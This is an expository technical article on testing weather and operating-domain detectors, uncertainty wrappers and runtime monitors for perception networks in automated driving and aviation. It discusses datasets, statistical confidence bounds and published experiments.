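A developer picks some *uncertainty sources*, conditions that make the perception network's output less reliable, and obtains images in which each one is present at a known strength. The detector should report each source when it is present and raise no alarm when it is absent. It is harder to test the detector directly on conditions that nobody listed, because nobody knows which images to collect.

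### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, explains a division that he developed with Vollmer. It sorts the uncertainty in a trained model's output by cause:

- *Model fit*: the model makes some mistakes even on good images of the intended kind, because it only approximates the relation between image and answer.
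- *Input quality*: it makes more mistakes when an image is dark, blurred or otherwise worse than those good images.
- *Scope compliance*: its output becomes unreliable when someone uses it in a setting for which nobody trained or tested it.

Kläs gives the example of a network that recognises traffic signs, whose scope might be all valid signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. The network is outside this scope on an American road. It could also be outside the scope on a German road after 2016, because Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017.

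An experiment by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, helps separate the last two causes. They trained object detectors on 30,000 images each from their collection of American driving videos. A detector trained on a random mix had an average precision of 29.5% in daylight and 26.0% at other times, a loss of 3.5 points. One trained only on daylight images fell from 30.6% to 23.6%, a loss of 7 points. About half of that loss therefore also occurs in a network that has learned from dark images, which suggests that poor input quality causes it. The other half comes from using the network outside its training conditions. The split is approximate because streets at night also contain different objects.

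Domain detection can address uncertainty from input quality and scope compliance if someone has listed the relevant conditions. For limits nobody considered in advance, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which is close to OOD detection. Neither method helps much with errors of model fit, such as failing to detect the road worker in grey overalls.

Rain counts as a loss of input quality if the ODD permits it, and as operation outside the network's scope if the ODD forbids it. A test should therefore include both permitted and forbidden rain, because the system may need to detect both.

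### Choosing the conditions

The conditions that matter depend on the network, though a list of bad weather is a reasonable start. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021), in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*, choose the conditions based on the network's errors. They ran a pedestrian detector on 10,000 BDD100K images and recorded whether it found each pedestrian. They also recorded the weather, the time of day, the type of street, the image brightness, the number of pedestrians and whether each pedestrian was on the road.

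They then ranked these features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature *C* reduces the uncertainty about the result *L*:

*I*(*L*, *C*) = Σ *p*(*l*, *c*) log [*p*(*l*, *c*) / (*p*(*l*) *p*(*c*))]

The sum covers every combination of result and feature value. Suppose half of the pedestrians appear by day, when the detector misses 20%, and half at night, when it misses 40%. With logarithms to base 2, the time of day carries 0.035 bits of information about the misses. If the detector missed the same share by day and at night, the value would be 0.

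Some features carry overlapping information, such as night and low brightness. The method of O'Brien and colleagues picks the most informative feature first. It then scores each remaining feature by how informative it is, minus the information it shares with the features already chosen, and picks the one with the highest score.

Such a ranking can put a dangerous condition too low because it also reflects how common the condition is. Suppose only 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, and the detector misses 80% of pedestrians in fog but 30% of the rest. Fog then carries 0.008 bits, less than a quarter of the value for night. A developer choosing conditions for a safety test should also compare the miss rates.

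### Adding damage to photographs

Many of these conditions are rare and hard to record, so researchers often add them to existing images digitally. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,307 series of photographs from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Each series contains 29 or 30 images taken as a car approaches one sign.

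1. They split the series at random, with 40% for training, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. All images of a series stayed in the same part.
2. They defined nine deficits: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.
3. They added each deficit to the training images at low, medium and high strength.
4. For calibration and testing, they drew combinations from 2.7 million realistic situations, which they had generated from historical German weather data and the locations of real streets.
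5. They kept each situation constant through a series, except for motion blur and artificial backlight, which can change as the car moves.

Tests need realistic combinations of deficits because deficits seldom occur alone. Rain often comes with dim light, and a detector that recognises each separately may fail when both are present. Groß and colleagues produced 28 versions of every calibration and test series, which gave 329,280 images each for the calibration and test sets.

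The data was built to test estimates of how often the sign recogniser is wrong, and was not used to test whether a detector can tell that the car is outside its scope. The same images could also test a domain detector, because the developer knows exactly what was added to each one. For example, a detector might report rain in 3% of the clean photographs and in 40%, 85% and 99% of the same photographs with light, medium and heavy rain added. Since only the rain has changed, it must have caused the increase. The average recall across the three rain levels would be about 75%, which would hide that the detector misses most of the images with light rain.

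Passing the test does not prove that the detector recognises real rain, because the detector may be reacting to a side effect of the editing. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a method for creating synthetic snow that overexposes bright areas, adds flakes, removes 70% of the colour, shifts the rest towards blue and darkens the image. A network could score perfectly on such images by detecting the blue tint. The monitor of Keser and colleagues did much better on synthetic rain than on real rain.

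### Simulated drives

A simulator creates the whole scene, so a developer can repeat one drive in different weather while every car and pedestrian stays the same. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, used the CARLA simulator to produce images of pedestrians up to 25 m away in a wide variety of weather. Like the traffic-sign study, theirs concerns error estimates, but one input to the estimate can come from a rain sensor or a network trained to detect rain. Mistakes by that detector would also make the estimate less accurate.

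Simulation is particularly useful near the limits of an ODD, because a developer can place a scene just inside or just outside. Suppose the ODD requires 300 m of visibility, and two detectors reject these invented shares of frames:

| Visibility | Permitted? | Detector A rejects | Detector B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 400 m | Yes | 2% | 30% |
| 320 m | Yes | 10% | 70% |
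| 280 m | No | 25% | 85% |
| 200 m | No | 80% | 99% |
| 100 m | No | 100% | 100% |

Both detectors would get a perfect score on a test that included only clear air and dense fog, yet detector A accepts three quarters of the frames at 280 m, and detector B would often stop the car unnecessarily at 400 m. Tests on severe cases alone are common, partly because those images are easier to label. Becker and colleagues, for example, removed images with weak signs of weather from their driving data.

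Sämann and Gross's detector had a perfect result on simulated streets, but this is little evidence of how often a car would fail to detect real fog, because the detector may perform differently with a real camera.

### Real recordings and their labels

Real recordings include the dirt, reflections and camera adjustments that simulators often omit, but their weather labels are less reliable because someone has to assign them afterwards.

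BDD100K contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. In each video, the frame at the tenth second is labelled with the time of day, the type of scene and the weather (clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, foggy or snowy). The weather labels don't record intensity, so drizzle and a downpour are both "rainy". When Yu and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the labels, its average accuracy across weather and scene types was only about 50 to 60%.

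That figure could reflect a weak classifier, inconsistent labels or overlapping categories. It also counts every confusion equally. Mistaking "partly cloudy" for "overcast" hardly affects a car's safety, but mistaking "rainy" for "overcast" could let the car continue outside its ODD. A developer therefore needs to know which conditions the detector confuses and how often.

*Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports numerous errors in another set of BDD100K labels, which assign a class to each pixel. It attributes the errors to a systematic fault in the labelling tool, which gave correctly outlined objects the wrong class. This is a good reason to check a sample of the weather labels before using them in a safety test, although it is not evidence that they are wrong.

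Even a few wrong labels can spoil a test of a rare condition. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show fog, and annotators label all 100 correctly but also mislabel 1% of the other 9,900 as foggy. About half of the images labelled "fog" then show clear air. A perfect detector would correctly report no fog in those images, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

Other collections have more detailed labels. Ouattara and colleagues had three people label every image independently and kept the label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, they marked the attribute as unknown or left it out. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes some of the borderline images on which a detector is most likely to fail. The labels include three levels of weather intensity and four of visibility, but people judged these by eye, so they cannot be used to check a visibility limit of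 300 m.

Developers sometimes throw away information about how strong a weather condition is. In *A CNN-RNN Architecture for Multi-Label Weather Recognition*, crowd workers rated how strongly each kind of weather appeared in an image, and the researchers then converted ratings of 0.5 or more to "yes" and lower ratings to "no". An image with a rain rating of 0.5 therefore gets the same rain label as one rated 1, while an image rated 0.45 is labelled as having no rain.

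Some test labels are ambiguous. Sural and colleagues took most of the frames for their weather test of ViLT from Boreas, a driving dataset recorded over several seasons. One group of frames showed rain by day or at dusk. On this group, ViLT was 41.3% accurate when asked whether it was daytime and 62.6% accurate when asked whether it was night. Neither "yes" nor "no" is clearly right at dusk, so these figures reflect both model errors and ambiguous labels. An ODD that specifies illumination in lux would avoid this problem, but the recordings would then need a light sensor.

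### From one collection to another

A detector that has learned the habits of one collection should do worse on another, so researchers test it on images from a different source. Ouattara and colleagues did this with three outside collections of weather images. These are some of the F1 scores for the type of weather:

| Network | Own test images | Kaggle | MWI | Image2Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
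| Shortened standard network | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Patch-wise network with Gram matrices | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Patch-wise network without them | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The networks hardly differ on their own test images. On Image2Weather, all of them lose 18 to 22 points, and the last one falls below the 78% that Ouattara and colleagues give as the minimum in their summary. The true loss may be larger, because they merged the classes into sun, fog, rain and snow for the outside tests, whereas on their own images the networks also had to distinguish fog from fog with rain or snow.

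Even these tests may not show how a detector would perform in a car. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) lists Image2Weather among several collections that lack street views or contain synthetic changes, which it says leads to poor generalisation in real driving. A detector may score low on such images partly because their subjects are unfamiliar, and a high score doesn't prove that it works on roads.

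The effect of moving between kinds of weather is also hard to predict. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports an experiment in which each perception network was trained on clear images and images of one condition from the ACDC street collection. For most conditions, training on images of the same condition helped most, but for fog, images of snow and rain helped more than images of fog. The name of a condition therefore may not describe what a network learns from its images.

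### Places, cameras and drives

A detector can also score highly by recognising the place where an image was taken. *ClearVision* (2025) classifies weather in images from fixed traffic cameras in Ames, Iowa. If most of the snowy images in such a dataset came from one camera above a crossing, a network could learn to output "snow" whenever that crossing appeared, and it would do well on test images from the same camera. Nothing suggests that this happened in ClearVision, but randomly splitting the pooled images from all cameras into training and test sets would not reveal it.

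The developer can reserve every image from some cameras, streets or vehicles for testing only. Recording each place in several kinds of weather also helps, because the detector then can't infer the weather from the place.

A related problem arises when training and test frames come from the same drive. From the videos they used for both training and testing, Ouattara and colleagues took an average of one training image every 63 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is about one every two seconds, so many test images were probably taken within a second of a training image.

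Successive test frames are not independent evidence, even if the training images come from elsewhere. Groß and colleagues combined their sign recogniser's outputs by vote over up to ten images of each sign. The recogniser was wrong on 7.89% of single images. If these errors were independent, the vote after ten images would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time, because at least five of the ten outputs would have to be wrong. In the experiment, the vote was wrong 3.69% of the time. The same rain or dirty lens affects every image in a series, so errors tend to occur together.

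This changes how much a perfect result is worth. Suppose a developer records 300 independent foggy drives and the detector reports the fog on every one. If its true miss rate were *m*, the probability of this result would be

(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰

If the miss rate *m* is 1%, the probability of no misses in 300 independent drives is 4.9%, and for higher miss rates it is smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. In general, *n* independent drives without a miss give an upper bound of about 3/*n* at this confidence level. A single miss in 300 drives would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 drives without a miss.

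Suppose instead that the developer has 9,000 foggy frames without a miss, all from ten drives. Treating the frames as independent gives a bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. But if the detector either works or fails for a whole drive, there are only ten independent cases, and the bound is 26%. The right bound usually lies between these two, because fog and surroundings change during a drive, but without more information, counting drives is safer. The same applies to the 329,280 test images of traffic signs, which show only 392 series. If a deficit were present in every series and the detector caught it each time, the cautious bound would be about 0.8%, however many versions of each series the developer produced.

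The 300 drives also have to represent the fog that the system will encounter. If they all pass through the same valley in the same car, they mainly show how the detector performs in that valley with that car.

### How many alarms are real

A low miss rate is not enough if the detector also raises many false alarms. Suppose that it is foggy 1% of the time and that the detector has a recall of 95% and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it accepts 95% of the frames without fog. In 10,000 frames from ordinary driving:

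- 100 show fog, and the detector rejects 95 of them.
- 9,900 show no fog, and the detector rejects 495 of them.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%. If *r* is the recall, *q* the specificity and *π* the share of frames with fog, the precision is

*rπ* / [*rπ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)]

On a test set where half the frames show fog, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. In ordinary driving, its specificity would have to rise to about 99% for half of its alarms to be correct, and to about 99.9% for 90% of them to be correct.

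Waiting for a second alarm does little to rule out a false one, because low sun or a smear on the lens that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Two alarms in a row would be real about 78% of the time if false alarms were independent, but the actual rate is probably lower.

Measuring recall requires many foggy drives, but a realistic mix of drives contains very few. Stratified sampling, one of the methods Kläs lists for obtaining representative data, avoids this problem. The developer samples foggy and fog-free drives separately, measures recall on the foggy drives and specificity on the fog-free ones, and combines the two using the share of fog in local weather records. The fog-free sample must include rain, low sun and dirty lenses in realistic proportions, since these are likely causes of false alarms. It must also be large, because to show with 95%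 confidence that fewer than 0.1% of fog-free drives cause a false alarm, the developer would need about 3,000 independent fog-free drives without a false alarm.

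## Does knowing the conditions tell how often the network will fail?

A correct report of rain makes a car safer only if rain changes how often the perception network is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues ranked features by how informative they were about one pedestrian detector's errors, and several ranked above the weather. The top six were image brightness, whether the pedestrian was on the road, the type of street, the number of pedestrians on the road, the time of day, and the brightness of the part of the image showing the pedestrian. Rain may still be dangerous, since such a ranking favours common conditions and brightness partly reflects the weather. But for this network, even perfect weather detection might have added little to measuring brightness.

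### The uncertainty wrapper

An *uncertainty wrapper* uses the conditions to estimate the probability that the network's current output is wrong. Groß and colleagues made their traffic-sign images with nine added deficits to test such wrappers. The wrapper needs no access to the inside of the network. Gerber and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Developers choose *quality factors*, conditions that may make the output worse within the intended setting, such as rain or a dirty lens. They also choose a way to measure each one.
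2. They run the perception network on labelled images and record the quality factors and whether each output was correct.
3. An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree. It splits the cases by one factor at a time, so that each leaf at the end of a branch holds cases with a similar error rate.
4. The developers run a second, held-out set of cases through the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. This set must have the mix of conditions that the system will encounter. From the counts they calculate an upper confidence bound on each leaf's error rate.
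5. A separate scope model estimates the chance that someone is using the network outside its intended setting. For a recogniser of German traffic signs, it might check the car's satellite position.
6. At run time, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and combines its bound with the scope estimate.

The bound in the fourth step depends on how many cases a leaf holds. If the leaf for dark, rainy images has 1,000 held-out cases with 20 errors, the observed error rate is 2% and the upper bound at 99% confidence is about 3.3%. With only 100 cases and two errors, the observed rate is the same but the bound is about 8.1%. Even with no errors, the bound is 2.3% for 200 cases and 8.8% for 50.

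For this reason, developers remove leaves that are too small. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to networks that identify blood cell types. It required at least 200 held-out cases per leaf for one cell type and 50 for the other three.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so in a tree with 20 leaves, the chance that at least one of the 99% bounds is too low can be as high as about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but successive frames from one drive are not.

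A cautious way to combine the two estimates is to count every output outside the intended setting as wrong. If the leaf's bound is 3.3% and the scope model gives a 10% chance that the car has left Germany, the combined estimate is 1 − 0.9 × 0.967, or about 13%. There is less evidence for the scope model than for the tree. Jöckel and colleagues did not build a scope model because all their blood samples came from the intended setting, and Gerber and colleagues compared only kinds of tree.

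### Jumps at the edge of a leaf

Gerber and colleagues tested wrappers on the object detector YOLOv3, using their simulated images of pedestrians. They built the trees from about 1.2 million cases, with weather varied evenly over its range. They used about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation, with weather drawn from ten years of German observations.

The Brier score measures the quality of the estimates. It is the average of (*u* − *e*)², where *u* is the estimated probability of an error and *e* is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. A wrapper that always gave the overall error rate would have scored 0.203. The decision tree scored 0.122, 40% lower, so the recorded factors explained a good deal of the variation in errors.

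However, those factors included the weather, the pedestrian's distance and how much of the pedestrian was hidden. When the detector misses a pedestrian, a simulator still records the distance, but a car with only a camera has no measurement of it. The result therefore probably overstates how well a wrapper could do with weather and light alone.

A tree's estimates also jump at the boundaries between leaves. If it splits the cases at 15 m, the estimated failure rate might be 5% for a pedestrian at 14.9 m and 12% at 15.1 m (invented figures). If the car starts a fallback at 10%, a tiny error in the measured distance can trigger it. The estimates can still be correct on average for each leaf, even though nothing about the pedestrian changes suddenly at 15 m.

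Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother methods. A random forest averages many trees with different boundaries. In fuzzy and soft trees, a case can belong partly to several branches, so a pedestrian near 15 m might count half towards each of two leaves and get an estimate of 8.5%. Of the last two methods, one averages several fuzzy trees and the other averages several soft trees.

| Method | Brier score | Part attributed to overconfidence |
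|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | under 0.000001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five methods smoothed the jumps, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree. Gerber and colleagues still consider the forest less attractive in many cases because it is overconfident, which is dangerous in a safety function.

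The overconfidence figures may exaggerate the problem. The usual calculation groups cases with the same estimate and compares that estimate with the group's error rate. A single tree gives only a few different values, so each group is large. A smooth method gives nearly every case its own value, and in a group of one the error rate is either 0 or 100%. An estimate of 10% then looks overconfident whenever the output is wrong, even if exactly one in ten such outputs is wrong. The soft tree's results fit this explanation, since miscalibration makes up 0.16238 of its total Brier score of 0.16239. Grouping similar estimates, such as those between 8% and 12%, would show whether the forest is overconfident. The total Brier score does not depend on the grouping, so the fuzzy and soft trees still did worse than the plain tree.

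Smoothing also makes the estimate harder to explain. A plain tree reaches each estimate by a single path, whereas up to 256 leaves can contribute to one estimate in a fuzzy tree eight levels deep.

### Predicting the error rate for a new mix of conditions

A wrapper estimates the risk at one moment. A developer may also want to know how often the network will fail over a whole winter, or in another city. *Network Generalization Prediction*, the method O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2021, answers this from a single test. The developer measures the error rate *g*(*c*) in each context *c*, such as day or night, and then weights these rates by how common each context will be in the new place:

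predicted error rate = Σ *p*(*c*) *g*(*c*)

Suppose a network is wrong on 2% of images by day and 8% by night. If 80% of the driving is by day, the predicted error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 3.2%. If the same network is moved to a delivery van that does 70% of its driving at night, the predicted rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.2%. The developer can calculate this from the van's shares of day and night driving, without labelled images from the van.

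With many features, most combinations would have too few test cases. O'Brien and colleagues therefore split their 10,000 test images in half at random 50 times, and each time used one half to predict the detector's performance on the other. Three features gave the lowest average error, 0.63%: image brightness in ten steps, whether the pedestrian was on the road, and the type of street (city, residential or highway), which together make 60 contexts. If a context had no test cases, they assumed the detector would miss every pedestrian in it.

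They then predicted what share of pedestrians the detector would find in the other 70,000 images, divided into day and night and into small and large groups of pedestrians. The detector found between 47% and 87%, depending on the category. The predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points for people off the road and by 2 to 5 points for people on the road. The range for people on the road leaves out large groups at night, for which there was only one image.

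All the predictions for people on the road were too pessimistic. The test images contained 11,169 pedestrians off the road but only 484 on it, an average of about 16 for each of the 30 on-road contexts. Some contexts had none, and assuming total failure in those lowered the prediction. A developer would rather have a prediction that is too pessimistic than one that is too optimistic, but it would be better to have more test images of people on the road.

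The experiment was also easier than a real forecast. O'Brien and colleagues counted the contexts in the same images for which they made the predictions, so they knew the exact share of images in each context. A developer forecasting failures for next winter has to estimate those shares.

The method assumes that the error rate within each context stays the same. This assumption can fail if a context covers situations of different difficulty and their mix changes. Suppose the 8% at night is an average of 4% on lit streets and 12% on unlit ones, which were equally common in the test. If the van drives only on unlit roads at night, its true error rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%, not 6.2%. Dividing night into lit and unlit streets would solve this but leave fewer test cases in each context. A new camera or a retrained network can also change the error rate in every context.

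O'Brien and colleagues saw such a failure when they used their error rates from BDD100K to predict performance on two other datasets. The predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points. They were too pessimistic for JAAD, which has mostly daytime videos from North America and Europe, and too optimistic for Cityscapes, even though its images show only daylight and fair weather.

### Drawing the boundary from failures

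Both methods so far estimate an error rate for each combination of features that someone has already listed. Another approach is to simulate the whole system and learn under which conditions it becomes unsafe. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, did this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps to steer an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller uses this estimate to steer.

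The researchers ran 500 simulations with different times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 m of the centreline within ten seconds and stay there. At each time step, the researchers recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft would meet this requirement in at least eight of the ten steps starting five steps later. They then trained a decision tree to predict this result, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the aircraft drifts too far. The training penalised missed failures more heavily than false alarms.

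The monitor may use only quantities that the aircraft can observe at run time. A simulator can record exactly where every object is, but a monitor that relied on those positions would be useless on a real runway. Torfah and colleagues also advise against using data from unreliable sources. For TaxiNet, they suggest that weather and time of day may be better inputs for the monitor than the camera image or the network's own output.

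The first monitor raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, which most people would consider ideal conditions. The aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and caused the network to make errors. On very cloudy afternoons there was no shadow, and the monitor raised far fewer alarms.

The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near the markers 1,000 feet along the runway, where black skid marks covered the white centreline. The first monitor had no information about skid marks, so more training could not have enabled it to detect the problem. After the researchers added this feature, the new monitor switched to a simulated human pilot after ten steps on the skid marks and back to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed them. Torfah and colleagues illustrate this with example runs, which show that the monitor can work but not how often it fails.

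*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, a 2022 workshop paper by Torfah and Seshia, applies the approach to driving and refines the monitor with counterexamples. In such a procedure, the algorithm learns a monitor and then searches the simulator for runs that the monitor misclassifies. It adds these runs to the training data, learns a new monitor, and searches again. This concentrates the data near the boundary, where a monitor is most likely to be wrong. But the procedure can't correct a mistake if the safe and unsafe runs look identical in the features the monitor uses, as they did before the researchers added skid marks.

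With enough simulated runs, such a monitor can have a statistical guarantee that it is very likely to be right on most further runs drawn in the same way. The guarantee doesn't cover a real runway with conditions that the simulator lacks.

The paper defines the ODD as the conditions in which using the network does not endanger the system, so an ODD in this sense depends on the network. Engineers had earlier retrained TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons and removed the problem with shadows, so a monitor learned from the old version would reject afternoons that are now safe. But an approved ODD does not change until someone revises it. A learned boundary is therefore closer to the model scope, although it describes conditions instead of single images and ignores errors the system recovers from. Engineers can still use it to identify conditions to leave out of the written ODD.

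Researchers are still developing such monitors. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, investigates decision trees that raise an alarm before a violation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) uses Markov models, which describe how likely a system is to move from one state to another.

### Estimating errors without naming conditions

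A monitor can also try to estimate the error from the network's behaviour, without a list of conditions. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) does this with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times on each image with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs differ.

Theirs was a segmentation network. Let *h*ᵢ be the share of runs that choose class *i* for a pixel, and *h*ₘₐₓ the largest of these shares. The uncertainty of the pixel is

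*u* = 1 − exp(*h*ₘₐₓ) / Σ exp(*h*ᵢ)

where the sum covers only classes chosen at least once. If all five runs choose "road", *u* is 0. If four choose "road" and one chooses "person", *u* is 0.35, and with a split of three to two it is 0.45. The score for the image is the average over all pixels.

Vogt and colleagues trained networks only on daytime images or only on clear-weather images, and tested them on other conditions as well. They compared the uncertainty of each image with the network's true error by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated:

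| Trained on | Same condition | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.68 | Night 0.77, dawn 0.68 |
| Clear weather | 0.74 | Rain 0.71, snow 0.66 |

The score therefore gives useful information about errors in conditions the network was not trained on. Disagreement between the runs can also identify the harder images within a single condition, whereas a wrapper given only "day" and "clear" would produce the same estimate for every clear daytime image.

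But an uncertainty score of 0.03 does not mean that 3% of the pixels are wrong, and developers would need labelled images to relate the score to the error rate. Vogt and colleagues write that their method tends to underestimate the error because the correlations are below one, but a rank correlation reflects only the order of the images, not whether the estimates are too high or too low. The correlations also don't support their claim that the method guarantees the expected performance. If every run makes the same mistake, *u* is 0 and the monitor gives no warning.

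Running a network five times per image also takes a lot of computing time. To reduce this, Vogt and colleagues ran it once on each of several successive frames and compared the outputs. At 30 frames per second, the score was 0.033 for a window of three frames and 0.065 for nine. With this method, part of the disagreement comes from movement in the scene, which grows with the car's speed and the time between frames. A fixed threshold could therefore produce more alarms just because the car is going faster.

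### Errors that remain in good conditions

Even a large difference in error rates between conditions is little help in predicting which images the network will get wrong. In the example with 2% errors by day, 8% by night and 80% of driving by day, a wrapper that always estimated a 3.2% chance of error would have a Brier score of 0.0310. One that knew the correct rates for day and night would score 0.0304, less than 2% better. Knowing these rates is still useful for deciding when to drive, because stopping at night would prevent half of all errors, but it doesn't help identify which 2% of daytime images the network will get wrong.

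Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, studied how conditions explain errors and how many errors remain. They ran the object detector YOLOv5 on BDD100K images and recorded when it missed an object. An algorithm then grouped the images by weather, street type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur, and learned rules such as "if the conditions resemble this example, the detector is unreliable". Each group has a typical image that an engineer can inspect.

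The algorithm found ten groups of images and rated two as unreliable. One contains clear city streets on very dark nights, and the other contains overcast city streets by day with a particular combination of brightness and contrast. It rated a group of snowy city streets by day as reliable. As with TaxiNet, the weather category was a poor predictor of where the network failed. Salvi and colleagues turned the groups into a written ODD that permits clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather but excludes the two unreliable combinations. About 87% of the held-out images fell within this ODD.

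Many errors remained inside this ODD. In their safety argument, Salvi and colleagues put the misperception rate there at 0.23. They multiply it by the chance of a stopped car ahead and assume that every miss causes a crash, which gives a crash probability of 0.00051 per frame. At ten frames per second, that would be about 18 crashes an hour. The assumption is extremely cautious, because the software that follows objects from frame to frame loses a car only after nine misses in a row, and a crash requires five more, or fourteen in total. An error rate per image is therefore not enough to judge safety, because it doesn't show whether the misses are consecutive, and fourteen misses spread over a minute may be harmless.

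Salvi and colleagues then tested whether their rules could catch the remaining errors. The published results imply that the detector missed at least one object in more than 40% of the images. This figure is higher than the one in the safety argument, probably because it also counts missed objects outside the car's path.

| Monitor | Share of images with misses that it caught | Share of all images rejected needlessly |
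|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 1.4% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 21% |
| Simple neural network | 7% | 5% |

The decision tree caught the most errors, but Salvi and colleagues concede that it did about as well as random alarms. Their own rules rarely interrupted the driving but also rarely caught an error. The rules caught none of the misses that could have led to a collision with a stopped car. The neural network caught about 85% of those misses but needlessly rejected 77% of images.

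These figures do not support the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than other monitors do. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the worst conditions and left little room for improvement. This is plausible for collisions, since there were very few, but not for misses in general, since the detector still missed objects in more than 40% of the images.

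Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it catches. The rules failed by that standard within the ODD, although they had helped to define the ODD. Once the system has excluded the worst conditions, a monitor needs information about the individual image to catch more errors. Disagreement between dropout runs is one possible source of that information.

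## What is gained by running both kinds of monitor, and what does it cost?

A check against the written operating domain and a score computed from the image miss different problems, so using both may catch more than either alone. Two aviation studies used both, one in flight tests and one on a collection of runway images. Both found benefits, and the second also measured how many correct outputs the monitors rejected.

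### A camera that looks for people

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe a system from the German Aerospace Center for air taxis that land on small urban landing sites. An object detector searches the images from a downward-facing camera for people, and the taxi must abort the landing if anyone is there. Following EASA, the researchers set limits for the aircraft and narrower ones, the ODD, for the network:

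| Quantity | Aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m |
| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s |
| Camera tilt | up to 45° | up to 10° |
| Position | the test airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield |

The network's limits come from the available training data and engineering judgement. Above 50 m, a person covers too few pixels, and high speed can blur the image. Keeping the aircraft over the airfield also keeps trees, cars and houses out of the picture.

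Each row of the table has its own sub-monitor. Satellite positioning gives the altitude above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the height monitor subtracts the ground elevation stored in a terrain map. The position monitor also checks whether the aircraft stays in a "tube" around its planned route and reaches each waypoint in time. The aircraft is also limited to daylight and good weather, but no sub-monitor measures either.

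A separate OOD monitor computes four properties of each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- *Brightness* is the average grey value.
- *Saturation* is the average strength of the colours, which haze reduces.
- *Entropy* measures how evenly the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels. If *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels at level *i*, it is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, divided by its maximum of 8. The researchers use it in place of contrast, for which there is no standard measure.
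- *Edge content* is the share of pixels at which a filter detects an abrupt change in brightness.

For each property, the researchers fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the values from the training images. Its density at the value *b* is proportional to *b*^(*α*−1) (1 − *b*)^(*β*−1). The monitor rejects values in the low-density ends of the curve, where there was little training data. If the fit for brightness gave *α* = *β* = 20 (invented values), about 1% of training images would be darker than 0.32 and 1% brighter than 0.68. A dusk image with a brightness of 0.25 would count as out-of-distribution.

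With such cut-offs at both ends of all four curves, the monitor could reject up to 8% of normal images. It would also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a bright image with weak colours. Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance to catch these combinations.

A safety switch combines the results. It marks the detector's output as trustworthy only if the ODD monitor and the OOD monitor both accept.

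### Twelve flights

The researchers flew a six-rotor drone twelve times in October 2022, with mannequins on the ground instead of people. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke at least one ODD limit, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°. They labelled a random sample of 587 of the 6,993 recorded images.

Over the whole sample, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the mannequins. Inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87. The ODD's limits therefore matched real weaknesses of the detector, although it still missed about one mannequin in eight within them.

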